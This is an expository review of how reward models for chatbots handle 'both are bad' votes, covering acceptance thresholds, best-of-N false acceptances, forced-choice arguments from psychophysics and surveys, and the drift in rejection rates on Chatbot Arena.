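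Rho and Lee treat an answer as acceptable if its score is above 0. At 0, half of annotators would accept the answer if they saw it alone. A positive score therefore means that most annotators would accept it, but 27% would still reject an answer with a score of 1.

The score measures how far an answer is above or below the acceptance threshold for its own prompt. Suppose a clumsy poem has a quality of 3 and people accept poems of quality 1 or higher, while a factual answer has a quality of 5 but people expect at least 6. The poem scores 2 and the factual answer scores −1, even though the factual answer has the higher quality. The reward model never estimates the threshold separately, so a low score doesn't show whether the answer is poor or the annotators are strict. Annotators' strictness can also change over time, as it did on Chatbot Arena. Chen and colleagues found that the share of "both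 are bad" votes there rose by 1.71 percentage points a month on unchanged pairs of models.

### Why the votes must keep their proportions

Engineers often balance the categories in their training data by deleting examples of the most common one. Rho and Lee warn against doing this with "neither" votes, because it moves the zero point that separates acceptable answers from unacceptable ones. Suppose 60% of all votes reject both answers, and a developer randomly deletes five of every six "neither" votes, so that they make up only 20% of the remaining data. Every score then rises by log 6, or 1.79, so an answer with a true score of −1.5 gets 0.29 and counts as acceptable.

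All the answers shift by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. A developer who knows what share of the "neither" votes she deleted could also subtract the 1.79. But the shift grows without limit as she deletes more of these votes, and if she deletes them all, as HelpSteer2-Preference did, only the Bradley–Terry model remains.

If the share of "neither" votes is very high, Rho and Lee recommend improving the language model first, for example by training it on good answers. If the share is very low, nearly every answer is acceptable and an ordinary Bradley–Terry model may be enough.

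### More answers, more false acceptances

With a meaningful zero, a best-of-N system can check whether its best answer is good enough to show. But this check becomes less reliable as N grows. Suppose that every answer to a hard prompt is bad, and that the reward model wrongly scores 1% of them above 0. A system that generates one answer will wrongly accept it 1% of the time, but if it generates 32 and keeps the highest-scoring one, it will accept a bad answer 27.5% of the time (1 − 0.99³²).

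Most prompts have some good answers, so Rho and Lee consider what happens when the number of good answers stays fixed and the system adds bad ones. An additional bad answer may outscore a good one and replace it. If the winner is already bad, an additional bad answer can only replace it with another bad one, so it can never turn a false acceptance into a correct decision. A larger N also brings in more good answers, but on a hard prompt they are too rare to compensate. If N becomes large enough, good answers will turn up, and the risk can fall again if the reward model recognises them.

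One proposed remedy is to generate answers in small batches and raise the score an answer must exceed as the total grows. In the tested version, the system generates 16 answers and returns the best one if its score exceeds a threshold. Otherwise it generates 16 more and compares the best of all 32 with a higher threshold. If that answer fails too, the system can decline to answer or pass the request to a person.

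To set the thresholds, Rho and Lee collected the reward model's scores on hard prompts. They generated 150 answers to each of 500 prompts and used a statistical test to find the hard ones, which under their settings were those with at most one answer scoring above 0. They then chose each threshold so that the best of N answers would have the same chance of passing as a single answer has of scoring above 0.

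If that chance is 1%, only 0.063% of answers to hard prompts score above the threshold for 16 answers, and only 0.031% score above the threshold for 32. The system checks twice, so the total chance of passing is 1.5%, still far below 27.5%. This calibration relies on the reward model to identify the hard prompts. If it overrates many bad answers to a certain prompt, that prompt won't count as hard, and its scores won't help raise the thresholds.

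### What the experiment found

Rho and Lee tested the method on film reviews. Gemma 3, a small language model with 270 million parameters, wrote continuations of review openings. A sentiment classifier replaced human annotators and scored how positive each continuation was, from −1 to 1. For each vote, the researchers gave rejection a score of 0, added random noise to that score and the scores of two continuations, and recorded the option with the highest result. They trained the reward model on 10,000 of these votes.

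With ordinary best-of-N, false acceptances rose from 104 at N = 1 to 210 at N = 32, although the average quality of the selected answers improved. Batches with a rising threshold reduced false acceptances to 63. The table compares three ways of using a budget of 32 answers.

| Result | Best of 32, threshold 0 | Batches of 16, threshold 0 | Batches of 16, rising threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad answer accepted | 210 | 225 | 63 |
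| Bad answer held back | 177 | 192 | 336 |
| Good answer accepted | 1,539 | 1,510 | 1,053 |
| Good answer held back | 74 | 73 | 548 |

(Each column adds up to 2,000, although the paper describes 1,000 test prompts, so the proportions are safer than the counts.)

The higher threshold accounts for the whole improvement, since batches with a threshold of 0 produced slightly more false acceptances than ordinary best-of-32. Those batches did save time, cutting the average from 7.98 to 6.16 seconds. A higher threshold on ordinary best-of-32 might have worked just as well, but Rho and Lee don't report that comparison.

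The stricter system also loses more good answers than the drop in average reward suggests. The average fell only from 0.486 to 0.466, but it apparently includes answers that the system would hold back. Compared with ordinary best-of-32, the stricter system accepted 147 fewer bad answers and 486 fewer good ones, so it lost about three good answers for each bad one it stopped. This tradeoff may be worthwhile for medical advice but probably not for film reviews.

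The simulated votes also made the task easier than it would be with people. The random noise followed the distribution that the formula assumes. The threshold was 0 for every prompt, so the experiment didn't test whether a reward model can learn that people are stricter about facts than about poems. The experiment also used positive sentiment, which is much easier to recognise than correctness.

Real votes are unlikely to fit the formula so well. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, used 1.8 million Arena votes to test the rule that one score per chatbot should predict every match. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, but their results against other chatbots implied only 60.3%. For different versions of the same chatbot, the gap in the log-odds was 1.37 times as large as the scores predicted. One explanation is that people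 compare near-copies on the few details in which they differ. Developers often train reward models on pairs of answers from the same language model, so the same problem could arise in that training, but Bakshi and colleagues offer this only as a hypothesis.

### An imaginary bad chatbot

Rho and Lee's formula has no outcome for ties. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a formula that covers all four kinds of vote from Chatbot Arena. Its model reads a prompt and predicts a score for each of 130 chatbots before any of them has answered. A reward model scores answers instead, but it could use the same formula.

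The formula, called the grounded Rao–Kupper model, extends the older model of ties with an imaginary bad chatbot whose score is always 0. If A and B have scores a and b, then

P(A wins) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + θ × exp(b) + 1),

P(B wins) = exp(b) / (exp(b) + θ × exp(a) + 1),

P(both bad) = 1 / (1 + exp(a) + exp(b)),

P(tie) = 1 − P(A wins) − P(B wins) − P(both bad).

The 1 in each denominator is exp(0), for the imaginary chatbot. Without it, the first two lines are the ordinary Rao–Kupper model. The number θ controls how common ties are, and the model predicts it separately for each prompt. When θ is 1 there are no ties, and the formula is the same as Rho and Lee's. (The last line follows from the fact that the four chances must add up to 100%. The paper's printed version omits B's chance of winning.)

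With θ at 3, the model makes these predictions:

| Scores | A wins | B wins | Tie | Both bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 44.7% | 10.5% | 35.8% | 9.0% |
| −2 and −3 | 10.5% | 3.4% | 1.7% | 84.4% |
| 2 and 2 | 24.2% | 24.2% | 45.3% | 6.3% |
| −3 and −3 | 4.2% | 4.2% | 0.8% | 90.9% |

The second-to-last row could stand for two correct answers, "Canberra." and "It is Canberra.", and the last row for two wrong ones, "Sydney" and "Melbourne". The ordinary Rao–Kupper model predicts the same votes for both pairs, while the grounded version predicts mostly ties and wins for the first pair and mostly rejections for the second. Leaderboards often ignore this difference. *RSI Arena* (2026), which rates models from people's votes, treats "both are bad" like a tie and gives each side half a win. If the current scores are 2 and 1, such a vote raises the weaker model's score, whereas the grounded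 formula would lower both scores.

Frick and colleagues tested the grounded version by using it to choose chatbots on the live Arena site. For each prompt, a router picked the chatbot with the highest predicted score out of 34 and showed its answer under the router's name. Four routers of different sizes took part in 8,616 comparisons in total. All four beat the best single chatbot, Gemini-exp-1206, which was rated 1364. The best router reached 1389, a lead that corresponds to winning about 54% of decisive votes.

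This shows that the scores were useful for ranking chatbots on a given prompt. But the router never used the zero, since it would have picked the same chatbot if every score for the prompt had been five points lower. Frick and colleagues didn't compare these routers with versions trained without the "both are bad" votes, so we can't tell whether those votes helped.

They did use the zero to estimate how reliably a chatbot's answers exceed a voter's minimum standard. By this measure, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger o1 were about equally reliable at writing suspenseful horror stories but differed in reliability at arithmetic. That is plausible, but the paper doesn't compare these estimates with how often people voted "both are bad", which would be easy because the votes already exist.

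### Declining because the choice is hard

A fixed zero makes sense if people decline because the answers are bad, but they may also decline because two good answers are hard to compare. Gerasimou's *Decision Conflict, Choice Deferral and Power Logit* cites a study by Redelmeier and Shafir in which some doctors would prescribe a drug when it was the only one available, but prescribed nothing when there were two to choose from. If the first drug was good enough alone, a fixed acceptance threshold can't explain why adding a second made them decline.

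Gerasimou's alternative, the power logit, raises the ordinary choice formula to a power p greater than 1:

P(A picked) = (exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)))^p.

The formula for B is the same with a and b exchanged, and the chance of declining is the remaining probability. When p is 2, people behave as if they judged the options twice and chose one only if it won both times. If the options are equally good, each wins both times a quarter of the time, so people decline half the time.

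| Scores of the answers | Share who decline, fixed threshold | Share who decline, power logit with p = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2, shown alone | 11.9% | 0% |
| 2 and 2 | 6.3% | 50% |
| 2 and 1 | 9.0% | 39.3% |
| −2 and −3 | 84.4% | 39.3% |

Under the power logit, unlike under a fixed threshold, adding an option can make people more likely to decline. It can also make them less likely to. In one of Gerasimou's examples, 1.9% of people decline when one of two options is far better than the other. Adding a close rival to the better option raises this to 50.5%, and adding a fourth option that is clearly the best lowers it to 29.2%.

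The difference matters for training. Suppose two answers are both excellent, and annotators behave as the power logit predicts, with 25% picking each answer and 50% pressing "neither". Rho and Lee's formula would give both answers a score of log(25/50), or −0.69, which would classify them as unacceptable.

However, the power logit can't replace the fixed threshold, because it treats every option as good enough on its own. It predicts that everyone would accept "Sydney" as the capital of Australia if that were the only answer shown. It also has no zero point, which is why the last two rows of the table have the same share of people declining.

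The kidney study offers a rough check of the power logit. If forced picks follow the ordinary logit formula, the power logit predicts more lopsided odds when people may decline. The odds were more lopsided, at 7.9 to 1 with the coin and 5.0 to 1 without it. But to match the 30% of the time that people chose the coin, p would have to be about 2.1, which would make the odds with the coin about 31 to 1. This calculation pools 15 different questions, so it is weak evidence against the power logit. The evidence that difficult choices make people decline is also disputed, as the replications of that research showed.

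Separate buttons for ties, indecision and rejecting both answers would reduce the problem, because only the rejections would lower both scores. The grounded Rao–Kupper model makes part of this distinction by separating ties from "both are bad", but Arena's designers intended both buttons for visitors who are unsure.

### Rating each answer separately

Developers can also find the zero point of the reward scale by asking people to rate each answer. They don't need a theory of why people decline to choose, and a pair of useless answers can stay in the data with two low ratings. The HelpSteer2 annotators rated each response for helpfulness before they stated a preference, so Wang and colleagues could compare ratings and preferences on the same prompts and responses.

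They trained versions of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. One learned to predict the helpfulness ratings, using squared error as the loss. Others learned from the preferences using the Bradley–Terry loss, either in its ordinary form or multiplied by the strength of the preference, so that "much better" counted three times as much as "slightly better". They tested the models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of answers in which one is known to be better.

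| Training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Preferences, ordinary loss | 91.5 |
| Preferences, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then weighted preferences | 93.7 |

The gap of 0.3 points between ratings and weighted preferences is too small to show that either is better. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters less than using all the information in it. Ratings did about as well even though RewardBench tests only whether a model ranks two answers correctly, which is what the Bradley–Terry loss trains it to do.

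Preferences still contain information that ratings miss. Annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. This may explain why training on ratings and then preferences gave the best result in the table. Wang and colleagues raised that score to 94.1 by moving the model's parameters further in the direction they had changed between the first stage and the second.

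However, the best-ranking model's scores no longer fit the rating scale. The model trained on ratings typically scores answers from 0 (unhelpful) to 4 (perfectly helpful). After the second stage and the extension, scores on RewardBench ranged from −33.5 to 2.7, and Wang and colleagues warn that these scores are meaningful only relative to those of other answers to the same prompt. They recommend the rating model for filtering training data, where a developer needs an absolute cut-off. A developer could keep both models, using the best-ranking model to rank answers and the rating model to decide whether the top answer is good enough.

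The HelpSteer2 annotators saw both responses while rating them, so the comparison doesn't show how well people rate an answer on its own. Ratings also leave the developer to decide which scores are acceptable, whereas a "neither" vote reflects the annotator's own cut-off. The developer has to set a cut-off for each kind of prompt, because an answer rated 3, or "mostly helpful", may be fine as a poem but not as advice on a drug dose.

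### Training on "good" and "bad" labels

Reinforcement learning doesn't normally need a zero point that separates acceptable answers from unacceptable ones, but having one could help if the language model can decline to answer, as in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026). If a developer gave declining a reward of 0, it would earn more than any answer that scored below 0. The language model could then learn to decline when it has no acceptable answer.

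Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, skip the reward model and train the language model on single answers labelled desirable or undesirable. As in direct preference optimization (DPO), an answer's implied reward is r = log(p_new / p_old). The method compares r with a reference point z, an estimate of how far the model as a whole has drifted from its starting point:

value of a desirable answer = σ(β × (r − z)),

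value of an undesirable answer = σ(β × (z − r)).

Training increases these values, so it makes desirable answers more likely and undesirable ones less likely. If annotators label both "Sydney" and "Melbourne" undesirable, the method pushes both down. DPO training on a comparison between them may also lower both, but the loss doesn't reward this because it depends only on their relative probabilities. Some of the lost probability may go to "Canberra", but the labels don't guarantee that.

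KTO did well in tests. On a set of school mathematics problems, a model trained with KTO solved 53.5%, compared with 40.0% for DPO. It solved 50.0% when trained on only one answer from each pair. In another experiment, a KTO model trained on one answer per prompt had 72% less data than the DPO model. It beat the reference answers 63.1% of the time, compared with 60.0% for DPO, a difference within the margin of error.

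We can learn little from these results about answers that nobody wants, because the labels came from preference datasets. Ethayarajh and colleagues labelled every chosen answer desirable and every rejected one undesirable, an assumption they call naive. If "Sydney" had beaten "Melbourne" in a forced choice, KTO would have treated "Sydney" as a good answer. Keeping only one answer from each pair doesn't solve this, since the label still comes from the comparison.

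In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on reward models. They split up pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data, kept one random answer from each, and trained a model to predict whether annotators had chosen it. Its accuracy on new pairs was only about 3% lower than that of a Bradley–Terry model trained on the full pairs, and the gap shrank with more data. Pairs have an advantage because both answers share a prompt, so the choice can be attributed to the answers. With single labels, training also has to separate how much people liked the answer from how much they liked the conversation that led to it.

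Han and colleagues also used labels that didn't come from comparisons. They trained a reward model to predict which messages from Meta's chatbot would get a heart from the user. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the actual change in the rate of hearts. Training a language model partly on this reward raised the rate by 28%.

But an answer without a heart wasn't necessarily unacceptable. Only about 0.1% of messages got one, and people often gave it when saying goodbye. After training, the share of the chatbot's messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. The reward model also sometimes penalised appropriate refusals. The researchers raised the share of hearts in the training data to 10%, which shifts the scores in the same way as deleting "neither" votes. By the same calculation, a message with a 1% chance of a heart would get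 a predicted chance of about 53%. The predictions can still be used to compare chatbots, but not to set a threshold for acceptable answers. Neither Han's team nor Ethayarajh's asked people directly whether an answer was good enough.

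## What is the case for forcing a choice?

An annotator who may reject both answers has to judge which is better and whether either is good enough. People differ in how strict they are about the second judgement, and the same person may become stricter over time. With a forced choice, annotators only judge which answer is better, and they can't skip pairs that take effort to compare. Psychologists used forced choice for these reasons long before reward models existed.

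### Seeing a dim light

To find out how dim a light a person can see, a researcher can use a yes/no task, showing a dim light on some trials and nothing on others, and asking each time whether there was a light. A cautious person says "no" whenever he is unsure, so his eyesight seems worse than that of someone who says "yes" at the faintest hint. *Visual processing* explains that an observer who won't report a stimulus on weak evidence gets fewer answers right than one who is willing to guess.

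In a two-alternative forced choice, a light appears in one of two places or at one of two moments, and the person has to say which. They can't answer that they saw nothing. Someone who believes they saw no light may still pick the right place far more often than chance would predict.

Signal detection theory explains why caution matters in one task and not in the other. Lesmes, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds*, use its standard model. Each trial produces a sensation whose strength varies at random, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The average strength is 0 without a light and d′ ("d prime") with one, so d′ measures the person's sensitivity. In the yes/no task, he says "yes" if the sensation is stronger than a level he has set for himself, his criterion λ. Then

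P(yes when there is a light) = Φ(d′ − λ),

P(yes when there is no light) = Φ(−λ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Three people who all have a d′ of 1 but set different criteria would get these results if half the trials contained a light:

| "Yes" without a light | "Yes" with a light | Correct answers overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 17% | 57% |
| 10% | 39% | 64% |
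| 40% | 77% | 69% |

In the forced choice, each of them compares two sensations and picks the stronger. The difference between the sensations averages d′, and because both vary, its standard deviation is √2. The share of correct picks is therefore

accuracy = Φ(d′/√2).

The criterion no longer affects accuracy, so all three people would be right 76% of the time. A researcher can recover their sensitivity as d′ = √2 × z(accuracy), where z is the inverse of Φ. The Bradley–Terry model has the same structure but uses a logistic curve instead of the bell curve.

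Forcing a choice also keeps strict annotators' preferences in the data. Suppose two annotators agree on which answer is better in every pair, but one rejects both answers in 40% of pairs and the other in 5%. If the developer deletes the "neither" votes, the lenient annotator contributes 95 picks per 100 pairs and the strict one only 60. On prompts with poor answers, the reward model may learn almost entirely from lenient annotators. With a forced choice, both annotators contribute 100 picks per 100 pairs.

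However, the vision experiment has a correct answer, because the researcher put the light in one of the two places, so saying "I can't tell" only withholds information. Asking an annotator to choose between "Sydney" and "Melbourne" as the capital of Australia is more like showing two blank screens and asking which one had the light, because both answers are wrong. In the laboratory, a researcher would notice that people were guessing, since their accuracy would be 50%, but an annotation project usually has no answer key to check against. The argument for forcing a choice works better when one answer really is better, even if both are flawed, such as a proof with one mistake and a page of nonsense.

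Vision researchers treat the criterion only as a nuisance, but a developer may need the acceptance threshold to decide whether an answer is good enough to show.

Forced choice also leaves some biases in place. The formula assumes that people don't lean towards one position. In *Individual Differences in Working Memory Capacity and Temporal Discrimination*, participants compared two durations, and most did not have a neutral criterion. A person with a d′ of 1 who leans towards the second position by half a standard deviation is right 89% of the time when the light comes second and 58% when it comes first. Developers can randomise the order of the answers so that the bias doesn't favour either one, but the bias still makes the picks noisier.

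Vision researchers can also measure caution instead of removing it. Lesmes and colleagues developed yes/no tests that estimate sensitivity and the criterion together, including one with a "Not Sure" response. The tests include very weak signals, which show how readily a person says "yes" when there is almost nothing to see. When the same people took yes/no and forced-choice tests, the estimated thresholds differed by less than about 12% on average. Lesmes and colleagues also cite earlier findings that yes/no estimates vary only 25–50% as much as forced-choice estimates from the same number of trials. One reason is that people who see nothing still get half of their forced choices right by guessing.

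A developer could borrow this idea by mixing in some pairs where both answers are known to be wrong and some where both are known to be good. The developer could then estimate how strict each annotator is from her votes on these pairs, and adjust for it when using her other votes.

### Preferences that a tie would hide

Wang and colleagues at Nvidia had a different reason to leave out a tie button. They wanted to "reduce sitting-on-the-fence behavior" and make annotators look more closely at small differences. When two responses had equal helpfulness ratings, annotators still showed what the researchers call a consistent preference in 45.5% of pairs. A forced choice can show that one response is a little better even when both are "mostly helpful".

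Weak preferences can be informative in large numbers. Suppose annotators pick the clearer of two nearly equal answers 55% of the time. One such pick is very weak evidence of a preference for clarity, but over 10,000 picks the clearer answers would lead by about 1,000 votes, while chance alone would typically produce a lead of about 100. If the annotators had called all these pairs ties, the developer would have learned nothing about clarity. The kidney study also suggests that undecided people often lean one way when they have to choose.

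The 45.5% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because averaging only the three most similar votes can make guesses look like a consistent preference. Suppose annotators see no difference and choose at random between the two "slightly better" buttons. Three annotators would all agree 25% of the time. With four annotators, at least three would agree 62.5% of the time, and with five, at least three would always agree.

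Three to five annotators judged each pair. If half the pairs had three annotators and half had four, guessing alone would produce a "consistent" preference in about 44% of them. Across the whole dataset, the annotators were clearly not just guessing, because their preferences closely followed the differences in helpfulness ratings (a correlation of 0.90). But that correlation comes mainly from pairs with unequal ratings, so it is weak evidence about pairs with equal ratings. A better test would be the share of equal-rated pairs on which all the annotators agreed, listed separately for three, four and five annotators.

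Even a real and stable preference may rest on a superficial feature. The guidelines allowed annotators to vote "slightly better" only if the responses were equally correct and followed the instructions equally well. Annotators then had to choose based on clarity, formatting and personal taste, with ties going to the shorter response. In the worked example, both responses explain photosynthesis correctly, and the annotator slightly prefers the one that has better style and formatting and includes a few more facts. A third of all pairs ended up as slight preferences.

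Users may well want clear, well-formatted answers, so these picks aren't necessarily mistakes. They become a problem if the reward model gives formatting so much weight that a well-formatted wrong answer scores higher than a plain correct one. Forced choice can't prevent this, because the label doesn't record that the annotator thought the difference was minor. The Nvidia scale did record it, so the researchers could give slight preferences less weight.

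Response order may also matter more when a preference is weak. Annotators slightly preferred the second response in 18.5% of pairs and the first in 14.8%. This 3.7-point difference makes up most of the second response's overall lead of 5.1 points. But the second response also got the higher helpfulness rating more often (39.3% of pairs versus 33.9%), so it may have been better more often.

The annotators' written reasons offer some support for forcing a choice. Wang and colleagues used a language model to classify the reasons. Annotators discussed correctness or completeness in 61.4% of them and stylistic qualities such as friendliness or charm in only 5.9%. They mentioned good writing in 38.0% and concision in 19.7%. But these figures cover all pairs, not just the close ones, and Wu's experiment with swapped answers showed that people can give convincing reasons for a choice they didn't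 make.

### "No opinion" as an easy way out

Survey researchers have long argued about whether to let people say that they have no opinion. One view, in line with Converse's work on non-attitudes, is that the option keeps people from inventing an answer. In *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality*, Krosnick and colleagues (2002) tested whether some people who do have an opinion choose "no opinion" to avoid the effort of working it out. Researchers call this satisficing, or settling for an answer that is good enough.

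Krosnick and colleagues studied the effect of offering a "no opinion" option in nine experiments across three household surveys. The people who chose it most often were those with the least education and those who answered secretly rather than aloud. People also chose it more often later in a survey and when they put little effort into their answers. Leaving out the option did not make the recorded opinions less reliable. Offering it therefore seemed to lose real opinions without improving the remaining data.

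Annotators often work under the conditions that made "no opinion" attractive. They answer many questions in a row, usually alone, and may earn more if they work faster. If they can reject both answers with one click but have to read two long texts to state a preference, some will reject answers they haven't read.

The result has shaped survey practice, but Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, think it should be reassessed. They accept that some people use "don't know" to save effort, but point out that we know little about how the option affects results in online panels, which most polling organisations now use. Online panels are closer to chatbot annotation than household surveys are.

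A careless annotator can still skip reading the answers when "neither" isn't an option. She can pick the longer one, or always the one on the left, and her picks will look like everyone else's. If she could vote "neither", doing so unusually often would at least give the developer a reason to check her work. Developers can also make rejecting both answers as much work as choosing one, as HelpSteer3-Preference did by requiring low helpfulness ratings for both.

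The survey results also concern people who say they have no view. An annotator who rejects both "Sydney" and "Melbourne" because she knows the capital is Canberra does have a view, and she has evaluated both answers. The research is therefore a better argument against a "can't tell" button than against a "both are bad" button.

### The same models, judged more harshly

A "neither" vote also depends on what the annotator considers acceptable at the time. Chen and colleagues used public votes from Chatbot Arena to test whether this standard changes. They couldn't just compare the share of "both are bad" votes in different months, because the models changed too.

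The researchers therefore used only pairs in which neither model had changed. Some of these models were dated versions, such as gpt-4-0314, that companies publish as fixed. Others had fixed, publicly available weights. The researchers excluded 23 names that could refer to different models at different times, such as "gemini-pro". This left 1,260,967 votes, cast from May 2023 to August 2024, on 2,231 pairs.

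The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. This estimate comes from a regression that gives each pair of models its own starting level and fits one monthly change to all of them. Because the regression uses only changes within each pair, a pair of weak models can have a consistently high share of these votes without affecting the trend.

Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in each of two periods, May to October 2023 and February to August 2024. The share of rejections rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. The later votes came about five months after the earlier ones on average.

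People's choices between the two models were much more stable. In 2024, the higher-rated model won 66.5% of the votes that picked a winner, and this share showed no trend. The 95% interval for its total change over those seven months is −1.9 to 1.9 points, while rejections rose by about 14 points.

This is a serious problem for a reward model whose zero point comes from "neither" votes. In Rho and Lee's formula, a rise in rejections from 15.5% to 23.3% lowers both answers' scores by 0.5 and leaves the gap between them unchanged. The same answer would score 0.3 in the earlier period and −0.2 in the later one, where it would count as unacceptable.

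Combining votes from different periods could also hide progress. The models on Arena in August 2024 had an expected score of 78% against those of May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. Yet visitors rejected both answers 19.4% of the time in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. A developer looking only at these rejection rates might conclude that the answers hadn't improved.

The stable choices are also relevant to the independence of irrelevant alternatives. If that assumption holds, a higher acceptance threshold leads to more rejections but leaves the odds between the two answers unchanged. The 2024 votes fit this prediction, but they are only indirect support because opposite changes in different pairs could cancel out in the Arena average. In the kidney study, by contrast, the majority share differed by five points depending on whether people could flip a coin.

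The evidence for stable choices comes mostly from 2024, when visitors cast 92% of the votes. The data begin in May 2023. Over the following months, the stronger model's share fell to 9.4 points below its starting level, and from December onwards it stayed 4.1 to 6.0 points below. The early figures come from few votes on a small set of models, but they leave open the possibility that relative judgements also drift.

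### Prompts, page design or people?

Rejections could have increased without visitors becoming stricter. People may have started asking harder questions, companies may have changed how they ran the models, or a redesigned page may have made the "both are bad" button easier to find. Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis in ways that should reduce or remove each effect.

| Possible explanation | Check | Monthly rise in "both are bad" votes |
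|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | Adjust for language, code, mathematics and seven difficulty tags | 1.63 points |
| | Use only easy, single-turn prompts in English | 1.30 points |
| Changes in how the models ran | Use only models whose answers stayed about the same length | 1.16 points |
| Changes to the website | Measure the trend only between one page change and the next | 1.03 points |
| | Leave out the final week, when traffic surged | 1.56 points |
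| Different voters | Compare each voter with themselves over time | 1.90 points |
| | Compare each voter with themselves on the same pair of models | 2.30 points |

The rise appears in every row, so it is hard to attribute to any one of these causes. The check on prompts is the least conclusive because the public log doesn't include the prompts' text, and prompts with the same difficulty tags can still differ in difficulty. Among prompts that the log marks as frequently repeated, the monthly rise was 1.61 points with a standard error of 0.96, so the true rise could be zero.

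The checks on voters identify people by a code based on their network address, so several people in one household or office may count as one. Shared addresses are unlikely to have produced a rise of this size, though. New visitors were also stricter from their first recorded vote, by 1.25 points for each month later they arrived. Using other chatbots may have raised their expectations. The strength of the models in a visitor's previous comparison made almost no difference, so the rise doesn't seem to be a brief reaction to seeing a very good answer.

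The votes can't show whether people's standards rose or whether they read more closely. Someone who has learned that chatbots invent references may start checking them and reject an answer she would once have accepted, even though her standard hasn't changed. If people did read more closely, the later votes are more accurate, and a developer who corrected the training data for the drift would bring back the earlier oversights. If their standards rose instead, the earlier votes were right by the standards of their time.

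Why people changed is also unclear. The average quality of Arena's models rose almost linearly over time, so the effect of experience with better models would look the same in the data as the effect of anything else that grew over the same months. The log ends in August 2024 and covers people who chose to visit a website for comparing chatbots. Paid annotators with written guidelines may change less.

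### Correcting for a moving standard

Chen and colleagues showed that developers can measure drift, at least on Arena, which makes it a weaker reason to avoid "neither" votes. They took 18 unchanged models that each had at least 10,000 votes over four months or more. For each model, they used pairs that didn't include it to estimate the monthly change in rejections, then subtracted that change from the model's own results.

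Before the correction, 17 of the 18 models appeared to be getting significantly worse. The correction reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Three models still had a significant upward trend and one had a significant downward trend, so the correction works well on average but not perfectly for every model.

An annotation project could apply the same idea by mixing a fixed set of old pairs into each month's work. If annotators reject more of these pairs than before, the developer can adjust the new votes by the same amount. Chen and colleagues note that fixed prompts and answers would be a stricter reference than fixed models, which still receive new prompts on Arena.

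This would require extra votes. If votes were independent, a developer would need about 340 on the reference pairs to estimate a rejection rate near 17% to within four points. At 1.71 points a month, the drift would take more than two months to exceed that margin. The developer might need more votes than this, because rejection rates on Arena also rose and fell together from week to week.

Even with the correction, the developer must choose which month's standard to use. If users now need better answers, the reward model should reflect that. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results by both a fixed standard and the current one. For training, the developer could adjust old "neither" votes to the current standard rather than adjusting new votes to the old one.

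On Arena in 2024, the share of votes for a winner fell by almost two percentage points a month on unchanged pairs. The share of ties stayed the same, and annotators rejected both answers more often. Forced choice avoids this drift in what annotators consider acceptable, because they only choose the better answer. Chen and colleagues suggest asking for a forced choice and a separate judgement of acceptability on every comparison. This would take annotators longer, but the developer would keep the preferences that are now lost when annotators reject both answers.
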